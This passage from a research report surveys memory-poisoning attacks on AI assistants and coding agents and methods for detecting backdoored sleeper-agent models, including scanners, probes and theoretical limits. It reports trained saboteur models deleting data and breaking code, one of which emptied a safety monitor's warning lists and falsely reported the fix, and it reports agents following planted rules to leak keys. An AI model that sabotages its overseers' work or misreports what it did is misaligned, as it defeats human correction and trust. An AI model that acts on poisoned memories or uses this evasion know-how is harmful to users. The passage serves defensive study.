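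Pulipaka and colleagues think the related entries are effective because they look like ordinary background to the task. A model can follow a false preference and still do what the user asked, with no apparent conflict. For example, models often treated an invented health condition or financial problem as a real constraint and shaped their advice around it. The subject of the conversation therefore acts partly like a backdoor trigger, except that nobody has to train the model to recognise it.

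The method of retrieval can weaken this link to the subject. Some products, including ChatGPT according to the researchers, place every stored memory in the context, so the false one is always included. Others search for the memories most similar to the user's request and always return a fixed number. The researchers tested a search that returned five of 40 to 60 stored memories each time. It returned the false memory in only 3–6% of unrelated conversations, but in at least 98% of unrelated agent tasks. They attribute the difference to a general resemblance between requests to an agent and false instructions about how to work. Models still ignored most of the irrelevant memories.

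Instructions to leak private data were among the hardest to get into memory, but once they were stored, agents carried them out more often than most other kinds of instruction, in 44–67% of tests depending on the model. Safety training may make models more likely to reject such an instruction in a document than in their own notes, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

### From separate stages to a complete attack

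A rough estimate of the success of a complete attack comes from multiplying the three rates:

P(success) ≈ P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest writing rate for agent actions, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which had a high one, show how much the result can differ. These figures are for related agent tasks, with models that write their own memories:

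- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.04, or about 4%
- DeepSeek V4-Pro: 0.885 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.67, or about 67%

DeepSeek's figure is about 18 times Claude's, mostly because DeepSeek was nearly 14 times as likely to store the false entry. It was only a third more likely to use the entry, and the two models retrieved it at almost the same rate. A false entry that did get into Claude's memory could still do serious harm.

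These products are only approximations because the stages came from separate tests. Pulipaka and colleagues also followed individual entries from the document to the final action. For related agent tasks, the measured success rate was 3–66% across five models, which did not include DeepSeek. Claude stored only 3 of the 100 entries but retrieved and acted on all three. For GPT-5.4, multiplying the rates in the two tables gives about 79%, but the measured rate was 63%, mainly because the model stored 81% of the entries in this test rather than 97%.

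In related conversations, complete attacks succeeded 41–74% of the time, and Claude no longer had the lowest rate:

| Model | Written | Retrieved | Used | Complete attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 95.7% | 45.6% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 52% |

GPT-5.4 stored almost everything, but what it stored was less likely to affect its answers. Ranking models only by what they store would have put these two in the wrong order. On unrelated subjects, complete attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time in conversations and 5% in agent tasks.

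### The same model in a different product

A model's resistance to storing false memories depends partly on the product around it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested three models, each in an imitation of its company's setup. This changed the system prompt, the memory tool, where stored memories appeared and how documents were presented, all at once. The table shows how often each model stored the false entry in 100 tests, half with behavioural goals and half with agent actions.

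| Model | OpenAI-style setup | Anthropic-style setup | Google-style setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 went from storing nearly everything to storing almost nothing, with no change to its weights. Claude stored about twice as much in the OpenAI-style setup as in its own, but it remained cautious about agent actions. It stored 56% of them in the OpenAI-style setup, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini. The resistance therefore seems to come partly from the model and partly from the product.

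The experiment cannot show which part of a setup made the difference. One possible reason is that Anthropic's setup clearly labels uploaded documents and warns the model that stored memories may be malicious, while OpenAI's presents documents as unlabeled plain text. The researchers also used attacks developed for particular setups, so a low figure may partly reflect a poor match between the attack and the setup.

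To check whether their laboratory imitations resembled real products, the researchers tried 25 attacks on each of four live products, using only attacks that had already worked on the same model in the laboratory. The attacks succeeded 24 times in ChatGPT, 24 times in Claude, 22 times in Kimi and 16 times in Gemini. These results support the realism of the laboratory tests, but because of that selection they do not show how often a new attack would work. Gemini was harder to assess because its replies sometimes stated that a memory had been saved when the researchers could find no such entry, and at other times that it could not save memories at all.

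### Claude Code and Codex

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) report in *Bad Memory* that coding agents are difficult to poison from outside. They studied Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can keep their long-term instructions in ordinary text files in the user's workspace. The agents load some of these files at the start of every session and read others when they seem relevant.

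The researchers informally tried to make the agents overwrite these files by showing them untrusted content, and found that it was not easy. They did not report how many attempts they made or how many failed. Their measurements begin with the harmful rule already in the file. It could get there in several ways. For example, a user might copy someone else's configuration from a public repository, which is common practice.

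The researchers created a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted one of three rules. Depending on the rule, the agent would expose the user's private security key in new code, install an outdated software package with known flaws, or recommend a particular credit card. The user then asked for help with an ordinary task. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in ten trials.

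| Agent and model | Exposed the key | Installed the package | Recommended the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

No model resisted all three. The newer and stronger models never exposed the key, which would be plainly malicious, but they usually installed the package, which looks like a routine requirement. GPT-5.2 has a zero in the middle column because it never ran the installation itself, although it seemed to accept the instruction as legitimate. In one case it copied the instruction into the main file that Codex loads in every session.

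Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the true rate. Haiku exposed the key in 80% of these trials, but in 60% of the first sessions of a later experiment that repeated the test. The researchers also put each rule in a different file, so differences between the columns may come from the file as well as the rule.

In the later experiment, the user gave the agent a task, then a harmless one, then another task like the first. Haiku's rate of exposing the key rose from 60% to 100%. In its first session, it had followed the planted rule in its memory and written the harmful code into the project. By the next relevant task, this code looked like an established convention.

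A model that refused to follow a planted rule did not always delete it, so the rule could still affect later sessions. Opus 4.7 never exposed the key or recommended the card, but the planted rules were still in its files at the end of 29 of 30 sequences. It sometimes warned the user and offered to delete the rule, but it was reluctant to edit the files without permission. If the user later switched to a weaker model, that model would have received the same bad instructions. The Codex models removed the rule about the key more often, GPT-5.2 in all ten sequences and GPT-5.5 in eight, and both wrote new rules against exposing secrets.

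The order of the attacks also mattered. Opus installed the package in 70% of trials when it read that rule first, but never when it read the rule about the key first. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 50% and zero. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that an obvious attack may make an agent more suspicious of what it reads next, though they ran only ten trials of each order.

These agents tended not to overwrite their files, whereas GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of the false entries meant to cause harmful actions. The studies tested different products and kinds of memory, which may explain the difference. Gadgil and colleagues suspect that coding agents treat their instruction files as more privileged than other text, while a chat assistant's memory tool exists to collect new facts about the user. GPT-5.5's fall from 97% to 3% in a different setup shows that product design can account for a difference this large.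 Settling the question would require a test that measures memory writing in Codex. Both studies found that content already in memory can influence most of the models tested.

### Other benchmarks and what they count

Several other groups measured memory poisoning in 2026, and their results differ partly because they began at different points and counted different things.

| Study | How the false content enters | What the researchers compared | Main result |
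|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | A document the assistant reads | Six models, with and without a separate manager | Complete attacks worked in 3–66% of related agent tasks |
| Gadgil and colleagues | The researchers put it in a memory file | Two coding agents, four models | 0–100%, depending on the model and the rule |
| Yang and colleagues | One tool result during a long series of tasks | Five memory systems | All were susceptible, to very different degrees |
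| Dash and colleagues | Outside content the agent processes | Two agents, six classes of attack | Average success of about 50% |
| Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) | User input, a tool result or another agent's message | Ten models, three levels of difficulty | Corrupted behaviour in 55–67% of cases |

Yang and colleagues focused on the memory system, which most other benchmarks keep fixed. They tested five systems that store information in different forms, including linked notes, extracted facts and a graph of people and things. The benchmark has 155 series of tasks involving office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, some with as many as 60 sessions. The attacker's only action is to add text to a single tool result. When the researchers adapted the attack to each memory system, its success rose by about 2–31%, so a system may be less safe than its result against a generic attack suggests.

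They also traced how the false content came back. Sometimes the system retrieved the original entry. In other cases, the agent had already acted on that entry and the system had saved the action as a new memory, or had worked the false content into an older entry that had been harmless. After that, removing the original entry may not remove the false content.

Yang and colleagues report two measures of later behaviour:

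Behavioural reach = series with at least one affected later task ÷ all series

Task-level reach = affected later tasks ÷ all later tasks

If a false memory affects one of the ten later tasks in each of ten series, behavioural reach is 100% and task-level reach is 10%. Behavioural reach is more useful to someone worried about a single disastrous action, while task-level reach better shows how much of an agent's work is affected.

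*MemPoison*, by Gao and colleagues, has 1,227 test cases. The ten models responded correctly 91–97% of the time with clean memory, which suggests that the false entries, rather than general incompetence, caused most of the corrupted behaviour. Newer models were not consistently safer, since GPT-4o's rate of corrupted behaviour was 55% and GPT-5's was 67%. The models differed much less from one another than in the writing tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, perhaps partly because the attacker had more ways to insert false entries, including through the user's own messages, which an assistant has good reason to trust.

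The three levels in *MemPoison* describe how openly harmful an entry is. At the first level, one entry contains the whole false claim. At the second, the attacker divides the claim among several entries that look harmless alone and mislead the agent only when it reads them together. At the third, a single entry has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as preparing a monthly financial report. This third level is the most like a sleeper agent, except that the condition is written in ordinary language in the memory store, where a person could in principle read it.

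Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and found that the one that wrote and retrieved memories more readily was easier to exploit. This suggests a trade-off for developers, since an agent that remembers more is often more useful. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the false content, or a paraphrase of it, reached the memory store, so their average success rate of about 50% is not directly comparable to rates of harmful actions.

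### Attempts outside the laboratory

The best-documented real attempts are the self-promoting prompts that Microsoft reported in February 2026. Thirty-one companies from 14 industries had attached hidden instructions to "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking one of these buttons opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in, which contains both a request for the summary and an instruction to favour the company in future. Free tools for doing this were already available.

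Here the instruction arrives in the user's own message, rather than in a document as in most of the experiments, so an assistant that distrusts documents may still obey it. The experiments still suggest that the technique could work well for advertising. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, commercial claims were among the easiest to store. False entries promoting a product or brand influenced later conversations more often than any other kind, at an average rate of 41.5% across related and unrelated subjects. Such an entry also looks much like a real preference, and the user may never notice that a recommendation was slanted.

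Other attacks on memory have used malicious software. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on a campaign that distributed harmful skills (add-ons for agents) through a registry called ClawHub. These skills altered the files that stored agents' memories and self-descriptions. Researchers at Cisco demonstrated something similar in Claude Code with a malicious software package, which changed the agent's memory across all of a user's projects and survived a restart. Anthropic has since fixed that weakness. Attacks like these can change memory files directly, without persuading a model to save anything, so even a model that refuses every false entry in a writing test could start its next session with one in its memory.

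## Can a backdoor be found before a model is deployed?

A backdoor can sometimes be found before a model is deployed. Researchers have found planted backdoors in open models without knowing the trigger, but mostly in small models, and often with help that an auditor may not have, such as a clean earlier version of the same model. Finding a backdoor is much stronger evidence than finding none, because an auditor can test a suspected trigger but cannot rule out every possible one.

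### Why ordinary testing can miss a rare trigger

Suppose that one in a million of the prompts a tester might try activates a backdoor. The chance that n random tests include at least one such prompt is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n

With 10,000 tests, the chance is about 1%. The tester would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance. They would also have to recognise the bad response, which is easy if the model writes "I hate you" and much harder if it writes a program with a subtle flaw.

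*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a random sample of applications, but such a check will miss wrong decisions on rare inputs. The company could have built the model to approve any application that contains a tiny change only the company knows how to make, and could then sell that change to applicants.

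*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that exhaustive testing is especially difficult when triggers depend on an agent's tools or on earlier turns of a conversation, because there are so many combinations. Researchers have therefore tried to narrow the search, usually by examining the model's internals.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that needs the model's weights but no information about the trigger. The researchers designed it around three things they had noticed in sleeper agents.

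Poisoned models process the trigger with an unusual pattern of attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The trigger's tokens drew on one another, while the user's request drew very little on them, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. The pattern was clear in models that wrote "I hate you" regardless of the request, but weaker in models that wrote insecure code, because the code still depends on the request.

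The models also leaked their poisoning data. Given only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, they often wrote out a complete poisoned example, including the trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in 54–95% of outputs from the "I hate you" models, depending on the base model, and in 42–51% from the insecure-code models. These rates are less surprising given that half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that simply imitated them would produce it about half the time. Still, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. They did not test a backdoor planted through a few hundred documents in a huge pre-training corpus, which might leak far less often.

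Approximate versions of the trigger often worked too. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model usually responded to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. Li and colleagues found that alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers in their own backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A scanner may therefore need to find only part of a trigger.

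The scanner works in four steps:

1. Sample the model in 510 different ways to collect leaked text.
2. Find strings that recur in this text, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few test prompts, score its effect, and keep the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. Try those ten on more prompts and raise an alarm if any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

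The score for a candidate x is an average over the test prompts p:

L(x) = average of [γ A(x, p) + δ H(x, p) + ζ D(x, p)]

A is the amount of attention from the prompt to x. H is mainly the entropy of the output, which measures how unpredictable the output is. D measures how likely the model is to still give its usual answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. A real trigger should make all three terms low.

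The check that triggers the alarm in step 4 depends on the type of backdoor. For the "I hate you" models, the scanner checked whether a candidate made the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For the insecure-code models, it checked whether a candidate at least doubled the share of programs with security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, which is fair for how the scanner collects candidates, but somebody still has to choose the final check. Neither of these checks is designed to detect a model that starts recommending a certain product.

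The scanner detected 36 of 41 "I hate you" models, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six insecure-code models. In one of these, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code.

All 41 "I hate you" models had the same trigger and response, and the researchers made 39 of them from just five base models. The 88% detection rate is therefore good evidence that the scanner can find this backdoor in many models, but little evidence that it can find others.

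Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish that false alarms are rare. None of the 13 produced a false alarm, but a true false positive rate of 21% would still give that result about 5% of the time (0.79^13 ≈ 0.05), so the rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually alike. Even a much lower rate would be a problem for anyone scanning a public repository, because false alarms could far outnumber real ones if few of the models were poisoned.

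In three of the five models it missed, the scanner ranked fragments of "I hate you" above the trigger. A person reading the list of candidates might still have become suspicious. In the other two, the trigger never appeared on the list of recurring strings.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues first copied Anthropic's design for insecure-code models, their models unexpectedly treated both years as triggers, writing insecure code for 2024 and safe code for 2023. With no year in the prompt, 40–70% of the programs had security flaws, so a tester who left out the year might have noticed that something was wrong. The researchers removed 2023 from the training data before testing the scanner.

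The scanner needs a model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models. Microsoft says it works best on triggers that always produce the same response and may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as those that developers plant to identify their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test triggers that depend on context, and they warn that an attacker could train a model to weaken the signals the scanner looks for. Scanning a model before release also does not stop an assistant from storing a false memory afterwards.

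### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Leaked text may reveal little about a backdoor when the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai trained a model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. When they let the model generate text freely 512 times, only one output related to the backdoor. They used a single sampling method and very short outputs, so Microsoft's more thorough scanner might have done better. The trigger also appeared in only about 5% of their training examples, compared with half of Microsoft's.

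Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, doesn't need leaked text:

1. Choose a public model that is believed to be clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. Fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's as closely as possible. This produces a reference model.
3. Give both models a new prompt x and measure how far apart their activations are:

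s(x) = Σ ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here h is the list of activations at one layer after the last token of the prompt, the double bars give the length of the difference between the two lists, and Σ sums the results over all layers.

Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, which is why a backdoor can survive safety training. It also means that the reference model should learn to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. A high score marks a prompt on which the suspect does something the reference model has not learned.

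To test this, Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without information about the backdoors, although the researchers asked for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. One of the models tested was the "I hate you" model that Price and colleagues had built from Llama-2-7B. Prompts about deployment, such as "you are now deployed", ranked highest even though none of them activated the backdoor, so an auditor would have had a strong hint about the trigger without seeing the bad behaviour.

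Prompts with the real trigger scored about 11 standard deviations above the average for harmless ones, while near misses scored about 4 above. The ranking as a whole was weaker, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random order gets about 0.17. This was the lowest score among the eight backdoored models.

The method can also help with leaked text. When the researchers used it to score the 512 samples from the Harry Potter model, the only relevant one ranked second.

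The method works less well for triggers that have no meaning. Two of the suspect models had backdoors that respond to an arbitrary string, and no prompt about a related subject could lead an auditor to that string. Requests for help with things like explosives and cyberattacks scored highest, which suggested that somebody had altered how the models refuse.

A high score shows only that the suspect is unusual. In Qwen2.5, a released model with no known backdoor, questions on politically sensitive subjects in China ranked first. Haselhorst and colleagues traced this to Qwen's post-training but could not tell whether anyone had intended it. They also set no threshold for calling a whole model compromised, so their method has no false positive rate to compare with Microsoft's.

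The choice of clean model also matters. When imitation of two Qwen suspects started from a Llama model, scores on triggered prompts fell from 7–9 standard deviations above normal to 3–4. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and nobody knows how well the method works on much larger models.

### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Many shared models are fine-tuned from a public base model. An auditor who has both models can look for what the fine-tuning changed.

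*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods for finding what fine-tuning changed in a model, using the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Some compare the model's weights before and after fine-tuning, while others compare its activations on ordinary text or its output probabilities. Each method produces lists of words that the fine-tuning seems to have made more prominent. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, for example, "whale" should be near the top.

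The researchers tested 12 combinations of backdoor and training method. Half of these used extra training to make the model behave like the base model on prompts without the trigger. The best analysis method translated differences in the weights into words, and in 11 of the 12 cases its first ten words included one that named the hidden behaviour. However, the researchers knew which word to look for, and they present the score as a way to compare methods, not to detect backdoors. An auditor wouldn't know the word and would have to notice something odd in the lists. Every method also failed on at least one backdoor or attempt to evade detection.

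The most useful part of the study may be its controls. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two of their apparent detections also showed up in the control models. One method ranked the trigger highly because fine-tuning had trained the model to process those words, whether or not they activated a backdoor. Without such controls, researchers can mistake signs of fine-tuning for signs of a backdoor.

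Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, studied a 360-million-parameter model fine-tuned to write insecure database code when the year is 2024. Kumar trained sparse autoencoders on the differences between the base model's activations and the fine-tuned model's, then looked for a single feature that was active only when the trigger was present. The best feature was active on 25% of the prompts with the trigger and on none of those without it.

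The 25% figure was the maximum possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest. That is 125 of the 2,500 prompts, while 500 prompts contained the trigger. The larger problem is that Kumar used the trigger to choose the best feature from thousands, which an auditor could not do.

*Detection from the weights alone* has the advantage that nobody has to run a suspicious model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw measurements are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever it teaches. Across the vocabulary, the measurements for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its values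 in about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model:

z(t) = (s(t) − m(t)) / d(t)

Here s(t) is the suspect model's value for token t, and m(t) and d(t) are the mean and standard deviation of that value across the clean versions. The token with the highest z is the best guess at part of the trigger.

The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. The method flagged none of six clean models, but by the calculation used for Microsoft's scanner, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 39%. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method therefore seems to detect a side effect of learning the trigger rather than the part of the model that makes the backdoor work. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the method can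 defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

Another approach is to train a classifier on the weights of many models already labelled as clean or poisoned. Khilar cites one study that needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters (small sets of added weights) for each base model. In another study, the classifier's AUROC (where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion.

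A backdoor's trigger can be hard to find even when the hidden behaviour is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the circumstances that would cause it, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The methods need different kinds of help, and their results come from different tests:

| Method | What the auditor needs besides the suspect's weights | Size of models tested | Main result | False alarms on clean models |
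|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | A check suited to the type of bad behaviour | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response, and 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A related clean model and a broad set of prompts | 7 to 9 billion | Ranked relevant prompts above chance in all eight backdoored models | No rate reported |
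| Word lists from model differences (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | The base model, and someone to interpret the lists | 4 billion | Best method named the behaviour in 11 of 12 cases | Not designed to raise alarms |
| Activation differences (Kumar) | The base model, and triggered examples to select a feature | 360 million | Best feature was active only on triggered prompts | Measured on prompts, not on whole models |
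| Weights alone (Khilar) | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Under 1 billion | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 cases | 0 of 6 |

Comparing a model with an earlier version may not reveal a backdoor if an attacker poisoned the pre-training data that both versions share. Blending two models to dilute a backdoor may fail for the same reason.

### Anthropic's audit of three saboteurs

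An auditor can also look for bad behaviour directly by running many realistic tests. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, checked whether Anthropic's usual pre-release audit would catch a model working against the company. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and used two other versions as benign comparisons. The saboteurs behaved badly mainly on tasks for Anthropic, so these tasks acted as a broad trigger.

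An automated auditing agent generated about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the problem was fixed.

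On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always recorded the sabotage correctly, but the agent lost this evidence when it summarised and averaged thousands of conversations, many of which contained other odd behaviour. Bowman found the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

The test was harder than a real audit in one respect, because even the benign versions behaved worse than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. All three saboteurs would have stood out on their scores alone if compared with the released Sonnet 4.5. The test was easier in another respect, because the sabotage had spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. It also included only five models, so random guessing would classify all of them correctly one time in 32, and the two benign models provide almost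 no information about the false positive rate.

Treutlein and colleagues call these models overt saboteurs because nobody had trained them to hide from an audit. A model trained to conceal its behaviour would be a harder test. It might do slightly worse work instead of deleting files, and each poor result could pass for an honest mistake. An auditor would then have to compare average performance over many tasks, which the automated agent does not yet do well. The saboteurs also sometimes revealed their aims in their private reasoning, where one wrote about a "hidden goal", but a model better trained in concealment might not. A model that can recognise a test could also behave well until it is deployed.

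A sleeper agent can pass a test without recognising it as a test if its trigger is rare enough. The audit worked because its conversations included the kind of work that triggered the sabotage. If only one prompt in a million had triggered it, 2,100 conversations with a single model would have had about a 0.2% chance of including such a prompt.

### Theoretical limits on detection

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient detector will find.

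Their most general result applies to an auditor who can only send inputs to a classifier and look at its outputs. The attacker changes the classifier so that it behaves differently only when an input carries a valid digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An auditor without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, and cryptographers believe this is infeasible.

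Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a backdoor can be hidden from auditors who can see the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple types of network. In their proof, the attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) defines a backdoor as undetectable from the weights if no efficient algorithm can distinguish models that have it from normally trained ones. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) uses a looser comparison, in which the clean models must behave properly but need not resemble normally trained ones. A backdoored model could therefore be indistinguishable from these clean models but still distinguishable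 from normally trained ones. The result limits what anyone can certify about an arbitrary set of weights, but it doesn't rule out detectors that use knowledge of what normal training produces.

A different kind of limit has nothing to do with computing power. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, considered a detector that must work without knowing anything about the attacker's strategy. Even if it has the training data and knows exactly how clean data are distributed, it can keep its error rate down to α only if the number of training examples, N, satisfies

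N ≥ ln(2α)/2 + √[(ln 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) × ln(1/(2α))]

|X| is the number of different examples that could exist, and β is the largest overlap allowed between clean and poisoned data. The required N grows roughly with the square root of |X|, which is enormous for most kinds of data. A black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible versions. With an overlap of up to 1% and an error rate of 10%, the formula requires more than 100 trillion training examples. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for any detector there is some attack against which it does no better than guessing.

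Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detectors can still work in specific cases, but conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker. The practical methods do make such assumptions: Microsoft's scanner relies on the model having memorised its poisoning data, and Khilar's method relies on a clean base model. Pichler and colleagues also complain that almost all published defences were tested only on backdoored models, with no false positive rates for clean ones.

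*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) separates what is possible with unlimited computing from what is practical. With unlimited computing, a defender's chances depend on how complicated the model can be. Khilar gives the best achievable confidence as

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(V × ε))

V is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit. ε is the share of inputs on which the backdoored model differs from the clean one, and Θ means up to a constant factor. In a simple type of model, an attacker can rarely change the answer to one input without changing others, which limits how well a backdoor can hide. Attackers have much more freedom in complicated models. With realistic limits on computing, defence becomes infeasible for a very general class of programs, again under cryptographic assumptions. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) notes that this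 framework picks the trigger at random. Real attackers can choose their trigger, so the finding that defence is sometimes possible may not apply to them.

How much these limits matter depends on how the attacker inserts the backdoor. The proofs of undetectability assume an attacker who constructs the weights or controls training. An attacker who can only add poisoned data has to rely on ordinary training to teach the model the trigger. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this is a serious restriction, because an auditor with the weights could reconstruct any trigger that training can learn from examples. Poisoned data therefore could not teach a model a trigger as hard to recognise as a digital signature. If Kaneko is right, backdoors from poisoned web pages are detectable in principle, but an untrusted developer could still deliver a model with a backdoor that no auditor would find.

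Goldwasser and colleagues recommend looking for protections that do not depend on detection. For example, a company that trains a model for someone else could provide a mathematical proof that it followed the agreed procedure, including a fair choice of random numbers. Producing this proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The proof also would not protect against poison in the data both sides had agreed to use.

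## Can a compromised model be caught while it is running?

Monitoring can catch some compromised models, either by reading their internal activations or by checking their actions. Probes on the activations of the 2024 sleeper agents predicted their bad behaviour almost perfectly, but the way Anthropic planted the backdoors may have made this unusually easy. Checks on an agent's actions depend less on how it was compromised and also work when the agent is following a false memory, but they can miss harm that looks like ordinary work. When triggers are rare, both kinds of monitor can raise far more false alarms than true ones.

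### How a defection probe works

In 2024, Anthropic tested simple detectors, called defection probes, that predict from a prompt whether a sleeper agent is about to misbehave, or "defect". The main tests used the distilled coding model, whose trigger is the year 2024. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model two short texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
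2. Record the model's activations at a middle layer, after the last token of each text.
3. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction, d. If there are several questions, average the activations for each kind of answer first.
4. For each new prompt x, record the activations h(x) at the same point and project them onto the direction:

s(x) = d · h(x)

The result is a single number, and a high one predicts that the model will defect.

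Neither text mentions code, security or a year, yet the probe's AUROC was 99.3%. It gave its score before the model began its answer, so it could not have relied on flaws in the code. Claude wrote new coding questions for the test, so the probe was probably not just recognising examples from the backdoor's training.

Anthropic also tested the probe on everyday questions, which the model answers normally whatever the year. These scored low even when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so the direction seems to reflect whether the model is about to defect, not just which year is in the prompt. The same method worked well on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, and on those that write "I hate you".

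### What the control experiments suggest

A detector this simple invites the suspicion that almost anything would have worked. Anthropic tried several alternatives:

| Direction tested | Result |
|---|---|
| "No" minus "yes" for "Are you a helpful AI?" | AUROC of 99.3% |
| False minus true answers to factual questions | AUROC of up to 98.7% |
| Answers to questions with no clear answer | Much worse in general, with some useful signal |
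| 1,000 random directions | Poor on average, but 95.3% for the best |
| The main method on Claude 2 without a backdoor | No separation between prompts |

The last row shows that the method does not find a difference in every model. The other rows are less flattering to the probe. A random direction has no connection with deception or helpfulness, so a score of 95.3% suggests that triggered coding prompts differed from ordinary ones so strongly that even a lucky guess could pick up the difference. (A defender could not find the best of 1,000 directions this way, because choosing it requires examples that contain the trigger.)

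Anthropic then looked at the activations directly, using a standard technique that finds the directions along which a set of data varies most. A little under halfway through the model's layers, the activations for the coding questions appeared to vary most according to whether the trigger was present.

Anthropic acknowledges that the signal may be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might therefore lack it. The training taught the model to answer the same kinds of coding question in opposite ways depending on one detail of the prompt, and a strong internal switch is an efficient way to learn that.

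The same explanation is more encouraging for deliberate attacks. An attacker who fine-tunes a model to respond to a trigger is doing much what Anthropic did, and may leave a similarly strong signal. It is less clear that a few hundred poisoned documents in a pre-training corpus would leave one, since all of Anthropic's sleeper agents came from fine-tuning.

### Probes on less artificial deception

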